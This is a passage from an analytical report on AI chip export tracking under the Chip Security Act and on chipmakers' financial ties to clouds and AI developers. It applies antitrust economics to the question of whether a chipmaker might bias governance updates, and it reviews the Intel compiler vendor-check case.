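Nvidia still has to apply the rule, and says it will do so worldwide. It is also setting up a team to assess the national security risk of its products, services and customers, led by a new vice president for global intelligence who will report to the chief executive. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, which also created an oversight committee on 17 November. These changes are sensible for a company suspected of lax export controls, but the executive in charge of assessing customers will report to the person ultimately responsible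 for investing in some of them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the committee passed. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so far as practicable. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

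The definition of a mechanism is very broad, covering hardware, firmware, software and physical measures, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Commerce would choose among the options, and how much a chipmaker controlled would depend on that choice. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, and customers can sign legal declarations, without Nvidia's help. But a chip can send location signals only if the chipmaker builds the feature, and the chipmaker could then change it through later firmware.

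In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to require exporters to incorporate the mechanism into the supply chain. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. The office estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could write rules and check reports, but they could hardly run a live tracking system for every advanced chip abroad, so exporters, chipmakers or contractors would probably have to run it. Nvidia already runs such a system.

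The committee's text calls for a report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Someone would have to interpret these failures, since a lost signal might mean a smuggled chip or a broken cable. If Nvidia ran the mechanism, its staff would have some say in how long each customer had to resolve the problem before it was reported to BIS, which is a small-scale form of selective enforcement.

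The act would let Commerce keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman objects that the act would not require this. A government record would also be a useful check on a chipmaker that reported some customers' lapses and overlooked others'.

According to Legistrack, a bill-tracking site, the 2025 version gives priority to privacy and confidentiality when Commerce adds further mechanisms. Legistrack's summary does not mention a ban on commercial use of the data by the company that collects it. Confidentiality might keep Cloud B's readings from the public without stopping Nvidia's sales staff from looking at them. Unless the final act or the Commerce rules restrict such use, Cloud B would have to rely on its contract with Nvidia and on general law for protection.

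The act would require much less than a flexHEG. An early draft avoided suggesting compulsory kill switches and barred features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until a feasibility study was done. In the March version, Commerce could require "enhanced" mechanisms only after an assessment that might take two years. It would then have another two years to act, so new requirements might not arrive until about four years after enactment.

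Congress looks likely to pass some version soon. In June 2026 Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding chip-security provisions to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Scott backed a group of chip measures for the final package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). The next day Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and that the text of the package might appear within days. Another of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access.

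### Conflicting accounts of what is feasible

The March text requires techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. That wording gives chipmakers some influence over their own obligations, because they know far more than Commerce about what their chips can do.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to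 confirm the account.

Both statements may be true, since a feature can work on a test bench and still fail across a million chips in dozens of countries. The trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations were opposing the deployment that would provide the proof. It says prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as technically feasible to develop. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for rough location.

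Foster's account rests on memory and comes from a supporter of the bill, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia misled anyone. But the episode shows how much lawmakers depend on the chipmaker for technical advice. If Nvidia said that one kind of check was easy and another impossible, few people in Congress or the Commerce Department could tell whether that advice suited Nvidia's partners.

Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to the licensing in the flexHEG proposals, and who issues and signs the licences would become a practical question.

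### What Nvidia owns or is buying

Nvidia already competes with some of its customers. Its cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Converge Digest, and Nvidia develops the Nemotron family of AI models. Nvidia keeps any profit from these businesses, so it would benefit directly from a rule that helped them.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share open AI models. Stan (2026) says in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the companies agreed the deal in September 2026 and that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The price is $12.9 billion, about twelve days of Nvidia's revenue at the rate it reported in August. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open, and the US Justice Department is asking how the purchase would affect competition.

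Hugging Face remains a separate company until Nvidia's purchase closes. Nvidia would then own the place where many developers look for models. Under a scheme in which chips run approved models without a licence, Nvidia might also have a say in which models the chips accept. It could then make its own models the easiest to find and run.

Nvidia may also buy Reflection AI, a developer of open models that it already backs. Stan reported in October that the two companies were discussing either a takeover or a larger investment. Nvidia remains a minority investor unless the talks succeed.

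The Groq agreement has a different purpose, and it gave Nvidia no extra customers to favour. Groq designed AI chips that competed with Nvidia's. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives, without buying the company, in a deal worth $20 billion. Nvidia gained engineering knowledge and perhaps weakened an alternative supplier, which could matter to a cloud that wanted to escape an unfair rule by switching to another company's chips.

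### Minority stakes

In the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on private securities, up from $1.5 billion the year before, and $40.6 billion on marketable securities, up from $26.6 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) takes these figures from Nvidia's cash flow statements. The private figure is the better guide to Nvidia's partnerships, because companies also use marketable securities to store spare cash.

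Chipmakers' largest stakes are in AI developers. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia in February 2026. Because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, a rule that helped one at the other's expense might do Nvidia little good, but a rule that helped both against a developer Nvidia had not backed could benefit it.

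Nvidia bought another $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, in January 2026. A minority investor receives only its share of any gain and usually cannot control the company. But CoreWeave also buys Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from CoreWeave's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder.

### Revenue shares and guarantees

Nvidia can have a direct financial interest in a cloud's sales without owning any of the company. In the summer of 2026 it introduced the AI Compute Partnership Program, which helped clouds finance purchases of its chips in return for part of the income. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026), which relies on BigGo Finance, reports that Nvidia could receive half of a cloud's revenue above a set threshold. If the threshold were $100 million, a cloud with $140 million in revenue would pay Nvidia $20 million.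 Sharon AI and Firmus were among the first to join.

Nvidia also offered to rent any capacity that a participating cloud could not fill. This made it easier for small clouds to borrow, because lenders knew that somebody would pay for the chips, but it also meant Nvidia would lose money if those clouds lacked customers. In September 2025, CoreWeave had disclosed a similar order worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia would buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032.

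By the end of August Nvidia had suspended parts of the new programme. PYMNTS gives no definite reason, but reports that some employees had warned customers about antitrust scrutiny. Prospective partners had also objected to Nvidia's proposed restrictions on how they rented out their capacity. Such restrictions show that a chipmaker can set rules for a cloud through an ordinary contract. Nvidia maintained that the broader business model was still active, so the programme may return in another form.

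The reported support for OpenAI is far larger. BigGo Finance, as cited by PYMNTS, put Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data-centre leases at up to $105 billion, more than the $96 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia reported in August. Because a guarantor pays only if the tenant cannot, Nvidia has a strong interest in keeping OpenAI solvent, even if it gains nothing extra when OpenAI does unusually well.

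### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google and Amazon are more vertically integrated than Nvidia. Google designs AI chips called TPUs, rents them out through its cloud and uses them for its Gemini models. Amazon has its Trainium chips, the AWS cloud and its Nova models. Both companies use their chips mainly in their own data centres, so a biased update to those chips would hurt their cloud tenants more than it would hurt rival clouds. For instance, an AI developer that rents TPUs might face a rule that favours Gemini.

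Google may already have some of the necessary tools. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Google's parent company tracks the location of its TPUs to guard against theft. This is much less sensitive than tracking customers' chips, because Google owns the TPUs.

Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which also rents their chips. Google had put in more than $3 billion by early 2025 and owned about 14 per cent, without voting rights, according to court filings that The New York Times obtained. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it. The Anthropic figures are old and give only a minimum for what the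 two companies have invested. Because Google partly owns Anthropic but also competes with it through Gemini, Google could gain or lose from a rule that hurt Anthropic.

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling AI chips to other companies, has the opposite arrangement with OpenAI, in which the customer can take a stake in the chipmaker. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which the full holding would be worth $96 billion. The warrant gives AMD no share of OpenAI's profits, but AMD would have a reason to keep an unusually large customer happy, and OpenAI would want AMD's chips to sell well.

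| Chipmaker | Partner or product | Kind of tie | Sum and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | DGX Cloud | Ownership | Hundreds of thousands of chips, May 2026 | Converge Digest |
| Nvidia | Hugging Face | Agreed purchase, not yet complete | $12.9 billion, September 2026 | Stan |
| Nvidia | Reflection AI | Existing investment; talks on a takeover or larger stake | No agreed sum, October 2026 | Stan |
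| Nvidia | Groq | Technology licence and hiring of executives | $20 billion, December 2025 | Stan |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Minority stake | $30 billion, February 2026 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Lease guarantees | Up to $105 billion, reported August 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Minority stake | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | Companies' announcement |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Minority stake | $2 billion added in January 2026 | Companies' announcement |
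| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Promise to buy unsold capacity | $6.3 billion, September 2025 | CoreWeave's filing |
| Nvidia | Nebius | Minority stake | Part of a $700 million share sale, December 2024 | Nebius's announcement |
| Nvidia | Sharon AI and Firmus | Revenue share | Half of revenue above a threshold; partly suspended by August 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Google | Gemini and Google Cloud | Ownership | No separate sum | Company's own businesses |
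| Google | Anthropic | Minority stake | More than $3 billion by early 2025 | Court filings and press reports |
| Google | Anthropic | Supply contract | Up to a million TPUs, October 2025 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Amazon | Nova and AWS | Ownership | No separate sum | Company's own businesses |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Minority stake | $8 billion by November 2024 | Companies' announcement |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Minority stake | Up to $50 billion, February 2026 | OpenAI's announcement |
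| AMD | OpenAI | Supply contract, with a warrant for the customer | Six gigawatts of chips; up to 160 million AMD shares, October 2025 | AMD's announcement |

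## When would favouring its partners pay a chipmaker?

A chipmaker that owns part of a cloud provider has a reason to favour it. But the provider's rivals buy chips too, and a chipmaker that harms them may lose more in chip sales than it gains through its stake. Economists have studied this trade-off in telephone networks, software and cable television. None of their models was built for governance updates, so the results apply to chips only to the extent that the assumptions do.

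### The case that favouritism doesn't pay

The sceptical argument comes from the Chicago school of antitrust, especially the legal scholar Robert Bork and the judge Richard Posner. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, quote Bork's claim that "vertically related monopolies can take only one monopoly profit". A chipmaker without serious competitors can already charge the most that clouds will pay for a chip, which depends on what they can earn with it. If a biased rule makes the chip less useful to Cloud B, Cloud B will pay less for the next one, so the chipmaker bears the loss.

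Farrell and Weiser illustrate this with a games console that each buyer values at $100 if many companies compete to make its games, but at only $70 if the console maker monopolises them. A console maker that earned $20 per buyer from the monopoly would have to cut the console's price by $30, leaving it $10 per buyer worse off. It would gain if the monopoly earned it $40 per buyer, but then the takeover would normally have created more value than it destroyed.

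*Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2018) lists two more Chicago school arguments, though it disagrees with that school. The first is that foreclosure merely rearranges who buys from whom. The second is that a company active at both stages charges customers less because it no longer adds one profit margin on top of another. The second argument matters when looking for bias, because a chipmaker's own cloud could win customers from Cloud B simply by getting its chips at cost.

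The single-profit argument holds only if the chipmaker can set its price freely, and it ignores the chance that a customer will become a competitor. Farrell and Weiser discuss eight exceptions. The best known concerns the Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly. Regulators limited what it could charge for telephone service, so it allegedly shut out competing equipment makers and made its extra profit by renting out telephones at inflated prices.

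### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the classic reply to the Chicago school. It considers a dominant firm that sets the market price and a fringe of small rivals that accept it. Anything that raises the rivals' costs makes them produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. The tactic pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can get for its current output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The firm profits at once, even if no rival closes. In one example, which resembles a governance update, a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

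Salop and Scheffman concede in a footnote that a monopoly supplier doesn't need to squeeze its customers if they use its product in fixed proportions and their costs per unit don't change with scale. They add that few industries fit this description. But their basic model also leaves out the possibility that the victims are the firm's own customers, which matters to a chipmaker.

*The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) accounts for the lost sales. In its model, one company is the only supplier of an essential input and fully owns one of the firms that use it. The firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. The number of rivals is fixed, and they all pay the same given price for the input. The supplier can raise costs for its subsidiary's rivals through delays or poor quality, but doesn't collect the extra cost as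 revenue. Economides proves that the supplier keeps gaining from raising this cost until the rivals are out of business.

Suppose, for illustration, that the input costs $20 to make and sells for $40, and that each finished product needs one input and has no other costs. The finished product sells for $100 minus $1 for every unit on the market. With a single rival, the subsidiary sells 33.3 units and the rival 13.3. If the supplier adds $10 to the rival's cost per unit, the rival's sales halve, and the supplier loses $133 of profit on inputs. But the price of the finished product rises from $53 to $57 and the subsidiary's sales rise to 36.7 units, which together earn the supplier another $233.

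Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, reach a very different result. In their model, a dominant supplier sells to firms that compete on price with differentiated products. It has an incentive to sabotage its subsidiary's rivals only if regulation holds down the price of the input. This is probably because an unregulated supplier can charge a rival more instead, which hurts the rival as much as a delay does and also earns the supplier money.

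A chipmaker can set the price of new chips, so it seems to have little need for sabotage. But it probably couldn't set the price of signing a governance update. A regulator would be unlikely to let it charge Cloud B whatever a valid update was worth to a company whose 50,000 chips were about to stop working. Cloud B has also already paid for those chips, so a new rule that makes them less useful hurts the chipmaker only if Cloud B later buys fewer chips or insists on a lower price. Governance updates therefore look more like the regulated input in Beard and colleagues' model than chips do.

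### Equal rules and unequal burdens

Economides finds that the supplier gains nothing by raising everyone's costs, including its own subsidiary's. Sappington and Weisman (2005), in *Self-Sabotage*, show that a formally equal burden can still pay if it falls harder on rivals. In their simplest case, a supplier sells its input at cost to its own affiliate and one rival, which compete on price. The burden must raise the rival's costs by at least this many times as much as the affiliate's:

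(2 − θ²) ÷ θ

Here θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two products are. The rival's costs must rise about 1.3 times as much as the favoured firm's at θ = 0.9, and 3.5 times as much at θ = 0.5. A check that slowed Cloud A by 1 per cent and Cloud B by 5 per cent would meet both thresholds. But a chipmaker that earns a large profit on each chip would also lose money if it sold fewer chips, so it would need a wider gap than the formula suggests.

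Whether favouring a partner pays also depends on how its rivals are harmed. Mandy and Sappington (2007) find that raising rivals' costs typically pays whether firms compete on quantity or price, but that making rivals' products less attractive often doesn't pay when firms compete on price. This is presumably because a rival that is losing customers cuts its prices. A check that slows Cloud B's chips raises its costs. A rumour that Cloud B fails location checks would put off its customers, and Cloud B might respond with discounts that hurt Cloud A.

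Mandy (2000), in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, concludes that one cannot tell from theory alone whether a price-regulated supplier would discriminate. He thought data on American telephone companies suggested that they probably would discriminate unless policy gave them reasons not to. Sappington, writing alone, cites two studies with empirical evidence of sabotage. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, list several studies in which cable companies tended to exclude television networks they didn't own. They also give the example of a refiner that charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent petrol stations.

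The evidence is mixed. Levy and colleagues also mention an American railway whose share price rose when a larger railway seemed more likely to take control of it. Investors apparently didn't expect the larger railway to sacrifice the smaller one's business to shut out competitors.

### A break-even test

Competition authorities use a few measurable quantities to judge whether a merged company would gain by harming its rivals. International Competition Network guidance (2024) lists market shares, profit margins and diversion ratios (the share of one firm's lost business that goes to another). *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (Competition Policy International, 2020) says that, to gain, the merged company's own business must win a significant part of the rival's lost sales and make a profit on them. Salop and Culley (2015) include this kind of "vertical arithmetic" among the ways to gauge foreclosure.

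The same arithmetic applies to a biased rule. Suppose Cloud B loses as much business as one chip can serve because of the rule, so it buys one chip fewer. A share D of that business moves to Cloud A, which buys the same maker's chips to serve it. The rest goes to clouds that use other chips, or disappears. Let m be the chipmaker's profit on a chip, p Cloud A's profit from a chip over the chip's life, after paying for the chip, and s the chipmaker's share of Cloud A's profit.

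The chipmaker loses m on Cloud B's chip but earns D × m on the extra chips for Cloud A, so its net loss on chips is (1 − D) × m. Through its stake it gains D × s × p. Favouring Cloud A pays if

D × s × p > (1 − D) × m

With invented values of D = 0.9, m = $20,000 and p = $15,000, the chipmaker loses $2,000 on chips and Cloud A gains $13,500. The chipmaker breaks even if its share of Cloud A's profit is about 15 per cent. With a 5 per cent stake, it would collect $675 and be $1,325 worse off. If it owned Cloud A outright, it would be $11,500 better off.

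The answer depends heavily on how much of Cloud B's business Cloud A can win:

| Share of lost business that moves to Cloud A (D) | Chip profit lost | Cloud A's extra profit | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $7,500 | None is enough |
| 60% | $8,000 | $9,000 | 89% |
| 80% | $4,000 | $12,000 | 33% |
| 90% | $2,000 | $13,500 | 15% |
| 95% | $1,000 | $14,250 | 7% |
| 98% | $400 | $14,700 | 3% |

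With these values, even a full owner loses money unless Cloud A wins at least 57 per cent of the lost business. That figure is invented, but there is some reason to expect the real one to be above half. *Vertical mergers without foreclosure* (Kadner-Graziano, 2024) shows that a supplier free to set the price it charges one of several competing buyers earns more dollars per unit than that buyer does. If that holds for chips, m is larger than p, and a full owner needs D to exceed 50 per cent.

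Levy and colleagues explain why a supplier with a small stake in a customer has little motive to favour it. The supplier bears the whole loss of sales itself but shares the gain with the customer's other owners. It is more worrying when a customer gains control of a supplier through a small stake, because the supplier's other shareholders bear most of the loss. Control can take much less than half the shares. British regulators decided that a 17.9 per cent stake in the broadcaster ITV let BSkyB, a competitor, influence ITV's policy. OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares would likewise give a customer a stake in its supplier, though nothing suggests that it will give OpenAI control.

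### What the test leaves out

The biggest omission is that Cloud B's customers might move to a third cloud that uses the same chips. The chipmaker would then keep the chip sale, although its affiliate would gain nothing. If E is the share that moves to such clouds, the condition becomes

D × s × p > (1 − D − E) × m

Suppose half of Cloud B's lost business goes to Cloud A, 49 per cent to unaffiliated clouds with the same chips, and 1 per cent to other chips. The chipmaker now loses only $200 on chips, and a 5 per cent stake in Cloud A brings in $375. A small stake is therefore enough to make favouring Cloud A profitable if hardly any customers can switch to other chips. The same is true if the chipmaker holds 5 per cent stakes in several clouds that together pick up half the business. Small stakes are therefore weaker evidence that a chipmaker has no motive when the chipmaker is more dominant.

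The test also treats the chipmaker's interest as a share of profit, but some contracts pay more. Under its suspended financing plan, Nvidia was reportedly entitled to half of a cloud's revenue above a threshold. An H100 rented for 80 per cent of the year at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour brings in about $19,200, so Nvidia would receive $9,600 a year from each extra chip above the threshold. With D at 90 per cent, the expected gain would be about $8,600 a year, compared with $2,000 of lost chip profit. A promise to rent a cloud's unsold capacity has a similar effect, because the chipmaker has less capacity to pay for each time a customer moves there from Cloud B.

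The formula also assumes that the chipmaker makes decisions as one company. Hunold and Schlütter (2019), in *Vertical Financial Interest and Corporate Influence*, cite an estimate that American television companies' downstream units counted only 79 per cent of the profits of upstream units with the same owner. If a chipmaker discounted its own cloud's profits as much, that cloud would need to win 63 per cent of the lost business, up from 57. But a manager whose bonus depended on Cloud A might skew a threshold even though the chipmaker as a whole would lose money. Farrell and Weiser note that businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product.

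### Protecting chip sales

A chipmaker with no affiliates could still want to punish customers who buy or design other chips. Farrell and Weiser explain why the single-profit argument fails here. Companies that sell something used with a platform know the market and would benefit from a cheaper platform, so they are likely to build one themselves, as large cloud companies have done with AI chips. If every big cloud depended on one chipmaker, a new chipmaker might have to build a cloud as well as a chip.

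The calculation is simpler than for affiliates, because s and p drop out. Punishment pays if it protects more chip sales than it drives away. Suppose Cloud B plans to buy 10,000 chips from a rival maker, but slow licences lead it to buy 6,000 of them from its usual supplier instead. At a profit of $20,000 a chip, the supplier has protected $120 million. But if the slow licences also annoy Cloud B enough that it switches another 8,000 chips to the rival, the supplier is $40 million worse off than if it had done nothing.

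The two motives also call for different amounts of secrecy. A chipmaker that wants to enrich Cloud A would prefer nobody to notice. One that wants to discourage customers from switching needs them to see what happens to those who do, while leaving too little proof for a court. Slow licences and selective inspections suit that purpose better than a line of code, because customers can infer the reason for a delay. An investigator who looked only at shareholdings would miss this second motive, since the chipmaker might favour every loyal cloud over those with their own chips. Nvidia's reported decision to give scarce chips to two young clouds with no chip designs of their own fits that pattern, though it involved no governance rule.

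### What would hold a chipmaker back

Customers who expect unfair treatment will pay less for chips. In the earlier certification example, three weeks of idleness cost Cloud B about $1,380 per chip. A cloud that saw a 10 per cent chance of such a shutdown would value each chip at $138 less, which would cost the chipmaker $138 million on a million chips. If the biased rule took away business worth 50,000 chips, and 90 per cent of it went to Cloud A, a chipmaker with a 20 per cent stake in Cloud A would gain $35 million. The $138 million loss from its damaged reputation would easily outweigh that gain. A full owner would gain $575 million and might accept the loss.

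Reputation restrains only bias that customers can detect or at least suspect. Some companies have gone further and left a market to reassure their customers. Farrell and Weiser suggest that this may be why Palm, which made handheld computers, separated its software business from its hardware business, and why AT&T gave up its equipment maker, Lucent. A chipmaker could likewise sell its cloud business, though Nvidia has been moving further into that business.

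A chipmaker that favours its affiliates risks losing the business of cloud companies that can switch to their own chips. But those chips also give the chipmaker a reason to punish the companies that develop them, so the clouds best able to resist unfair treatment are the ones it would most like to discourage. Switching is also slow, because a new chip takes years to design and customers have to adapt their software.

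This restraint is weaker when chips are sold out, because the chipmaker can sell Cloud B's chip to the next company in the queue and loses nothing by driving Cloud B away. Favouritism would be less attractive in a glut, unless the chipmaker had promised to pay for a partner's idle chips. If Cloud A already has idle chips, it can serve Cloud B's former customers without buying more, and the chipmaker loses the full $20,000 on the chip that Cloud B didn't buy. Even if the chipmaker owned all of Cloud A, favouritism would then bring in only $13,500.

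Legal risk is most likely to deter a chipmaker with little to gain. Suppose the penalty for a biased rule were $5 billion. The chipmaker with the 20 per cent stake and a $35 million gain would expect to lose money if the chance of punishment were above 0.7 per cent. For the full owner, the chance would have to be above 11.5 per cent. Mandy's countermeasures include direct penalties, separate management of the affiliate and more competition among suppliers. In the break-even test, separate management would reduce the weight the chipmaker gives to its affiliate's profits, and competition would make it easier for Cloud B's customers to switch to other chips.

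### Nvidia and Google

Nvidia earns its money mainly by selling chips to companies that compete with one another, so it has a lot to lose by harming any of them. Its minority stakes in clouds would be a poor reason to take that risk if customers could easily switch to other chips. But most can't, and Nvidia has interests in several clouds, so its motive to favour them is stronger than any one stake suggests. The revenue shares and capacity guarantees probably matter more than the equity. Protecting chip sales still looks like the stronger motive overall, because chips are Nvidia's core business and it would have this motive even if it sold every investment.

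Google owns its cloud and its Gemini models outright, so s is 1, or a little less if its divisions don't fully cooperate. Its likely victims are AI developers that rent its TPU chips and compete with Gemini. In the test, m becomes Google's profit from renting out a chip, and D becomes the share of the developer's lost business that goes to Gemini. D may well be too low for favouring Gemini to pay. Suppose Gemini has 30 per cent of the market, the developer 30 per cent and a third company 40 per cent. If the developer's lost customers split between the other two in proportion to their market shares, Gemini would win 43 per cent of them, less than the 57 per cent needed under the earlier values.

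If the developer were Anthropic, Google would also lose money through its 14 per cent stake. At the same $15,000 of profit per chip, that would cost Google another $2,100 per chip and raise the required share to 63 per cent. But a developer that has signed a long contract and tuned its software for TPUs can't leave quickly. Until the contract ends, Google would keep the rent while Gemini gained some of the developer's customers, and even a small share of them could make the bias profitable.

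## What happened when Intel's compiler treated rival processors differently?

A chipmaker with a motive to disadvantage competitors may not act on it. The closest precedent is Intel's compiler, a widely used programming tool. Programs built with it often ran slower than necessary on competitors' processors, because the compiler added code that checked who had made the chip. Intel settled with its main competitor in 2009 and with the US government in 2010. It admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement, and neither case produced a finding of liability.

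### How a program chooses its instructions

Intel, Microsoft and several open-source projects make compilers, which turn code in languages such as C++ into processor instructions. Intel also publishes function libraries, collections of ready-made routines for jobs such as matrix algebra.

The processors in this case all belong to the x86 family, so they can run the same programs. Intel dominated the market, AMD was its only significant competitor, and VIA, a small Taiwanese company, made a few. A processor's instruction set is the list of instructions it can execute, and chipmakers extend it from time to time. One extension, SSE2, lets a processor do four additions with a single instruction, and SSE3 and AVX came later. A program can crash if it uses an instruction that the processor lacks, so a programmer who wants speed on new machines without losing customers with old ones needs more than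 one version of the code.

A compiler can put several versions of a routine into one program, along with a CPU dispatcher, a small piece of code that picks a version when the program runs. Every x86 processor reports which extensions it supports, which is the information the dispatcher needs. The processor also reports a vendor name, which is "GenuineIntel" for Intel, "AuthenticAMD" for AMD and "CentaurHauls" for VIA. SemiAccurate's *Intel's benchmarking antics questioned* (2019) points out that some software needs the vendor name to run correctly, so reading it is not wrong in itself.

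### What Fog found

Agner Fog, who writes manuals on making software run faster, complained to Intel about its dispatcher in January 2007 and published his findings almost three years later. Fog (2009) explains in *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* that the dispatcher first read the vendor name. If the name was "GenuineIntel", the dispatcher checked which extensions the chip supported and ran the best version of the code. If the name was anything else, it usually ran the slowest version, even on a chip that supported a faster one. The program still worked, so a software maker had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

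The slowest version of the code was slower in older compilers. In an August 2010 survey of Intel's tools, Fog found that up to version 10 of the compiler, the default 32-bit code for other companies' chips used only the instructions of the 386, a processor from 1985. Version 11 raised the default to SSE2, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Programmers who knew there was a reason to change the default could also do so.

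The survey also found that one Intel library, Intel Performance Primitives, treated all brands equally in every version Fog tried. The Math Kernel Library (MKL), which many scientific programs use, gave all brands the same instruction sets in versions 8 and 9, but not in version 7 or the 64-bit form of version 10. This uneven record shows that Intel knew how to write a fair dispatcher, though it doesn't look like the result of a single company-wide plan.

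The problem affected even AMD's own maths library. AMD had built one version of it with Intel's Fortran compiler, and Fog found that some functions in that version ran faster on a chip identified as Intel's. He traced the largest difference to a random-number function, which called an Intel logarithm routine. The routine had three versions, and the dispatcher ran the most basic one on every non-Intel chip.

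Fog doubted that Intel made money from the compiler and thought it existed to support sales of Intel's processors. If so, Intel's motive was to protect chip sales, which is also the motive that would matter most to Nvidia.

### The VIA Nano test

Most processors have a fixed vendor name, but the name on VIA's Nano can be changed, so the same chip can be tested under different names. OSNews reports that the technology site Ars Technica did this using PCMark 2005, a program that scores a computer's speed. The Nano's memory score was 10 per cent higher when it was named "AuthenticAMD" than under its own name, and 47.4 per cent higher when it was named "GenuineIntel".

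The hardware didn't change, so the gain must have come from software that read the name. The Nano ran the faster code without trouble, so in this test at least, compatibility didn't require the slower code.

But one benchmark cannot show how much speed ordinary programs lost, and this score covered only memory. It also cannot show whose code was reading the name. Intel's dispatcher, as Fog describes it, put AMD and VIA chips in the same category, so it doesn't explain why the Nano gained 10 per cent from AMD's name, and some of the difference probably came from elsewhere. According to a description quoted in HotHardware's *Foxconn's WinFast 755FXK8AA-8EKRS*, PCMark's makers wrote the previous version's memory tests partly in assembly, a language for choosing processor instructions by hand. If they did the same for PCMark 2005, they may have written separate code for each brand themselves.

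Other companies' software made such checks too, sometimes with worse results. The Tech Report could not install 64-bit Windows on a computer with VIA's Nano processor, because the installer checked for Intel's or AMD's name and crashed when it found VIA's. Microsoft had no obvious reason to harm VIA and offered a fix for one of the affected versions, so its programmers had probably just forgotten to account for a third vendor.

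To find out how common the problem was, Fog published a tool in January 2010 for renaming VIA chips, and the Russian website iXBT used it to test a wide range of programs. Several ran at different speeds under different names. Mathcad, a mathematics program, for example, inverted matrices more than twice as fast when the VIA chip was renamed as an Intel Pentium 4. Fog used a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, to confirm that Mathcad was loading different versions of Intel's MKL for different chips.

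The problem in Matlab, another mathematics program, was in its own settings files, which specified suitable libraries for Intel and AMD chips but only a default for VIA chips. Editing those files more than doubled the speed of some tasks, and any effect from Intel's dispatchers was too small for Fog to measure reliably. Someone who checked only whether speed depended on the vendor name would have blamed Intel for both programs.

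### Intel's defence

Intel's engineers told Fog they had designed the dispatcher to get the best performance from both Intel and AMD processors. They admitted one exception, SSE3, and said they had developed that version of the compiler before AMD's chips supported SSE3. Fog replied that the dispatcher also withheld SSE and SSE2 from AMD chips, and still did almost three years later.

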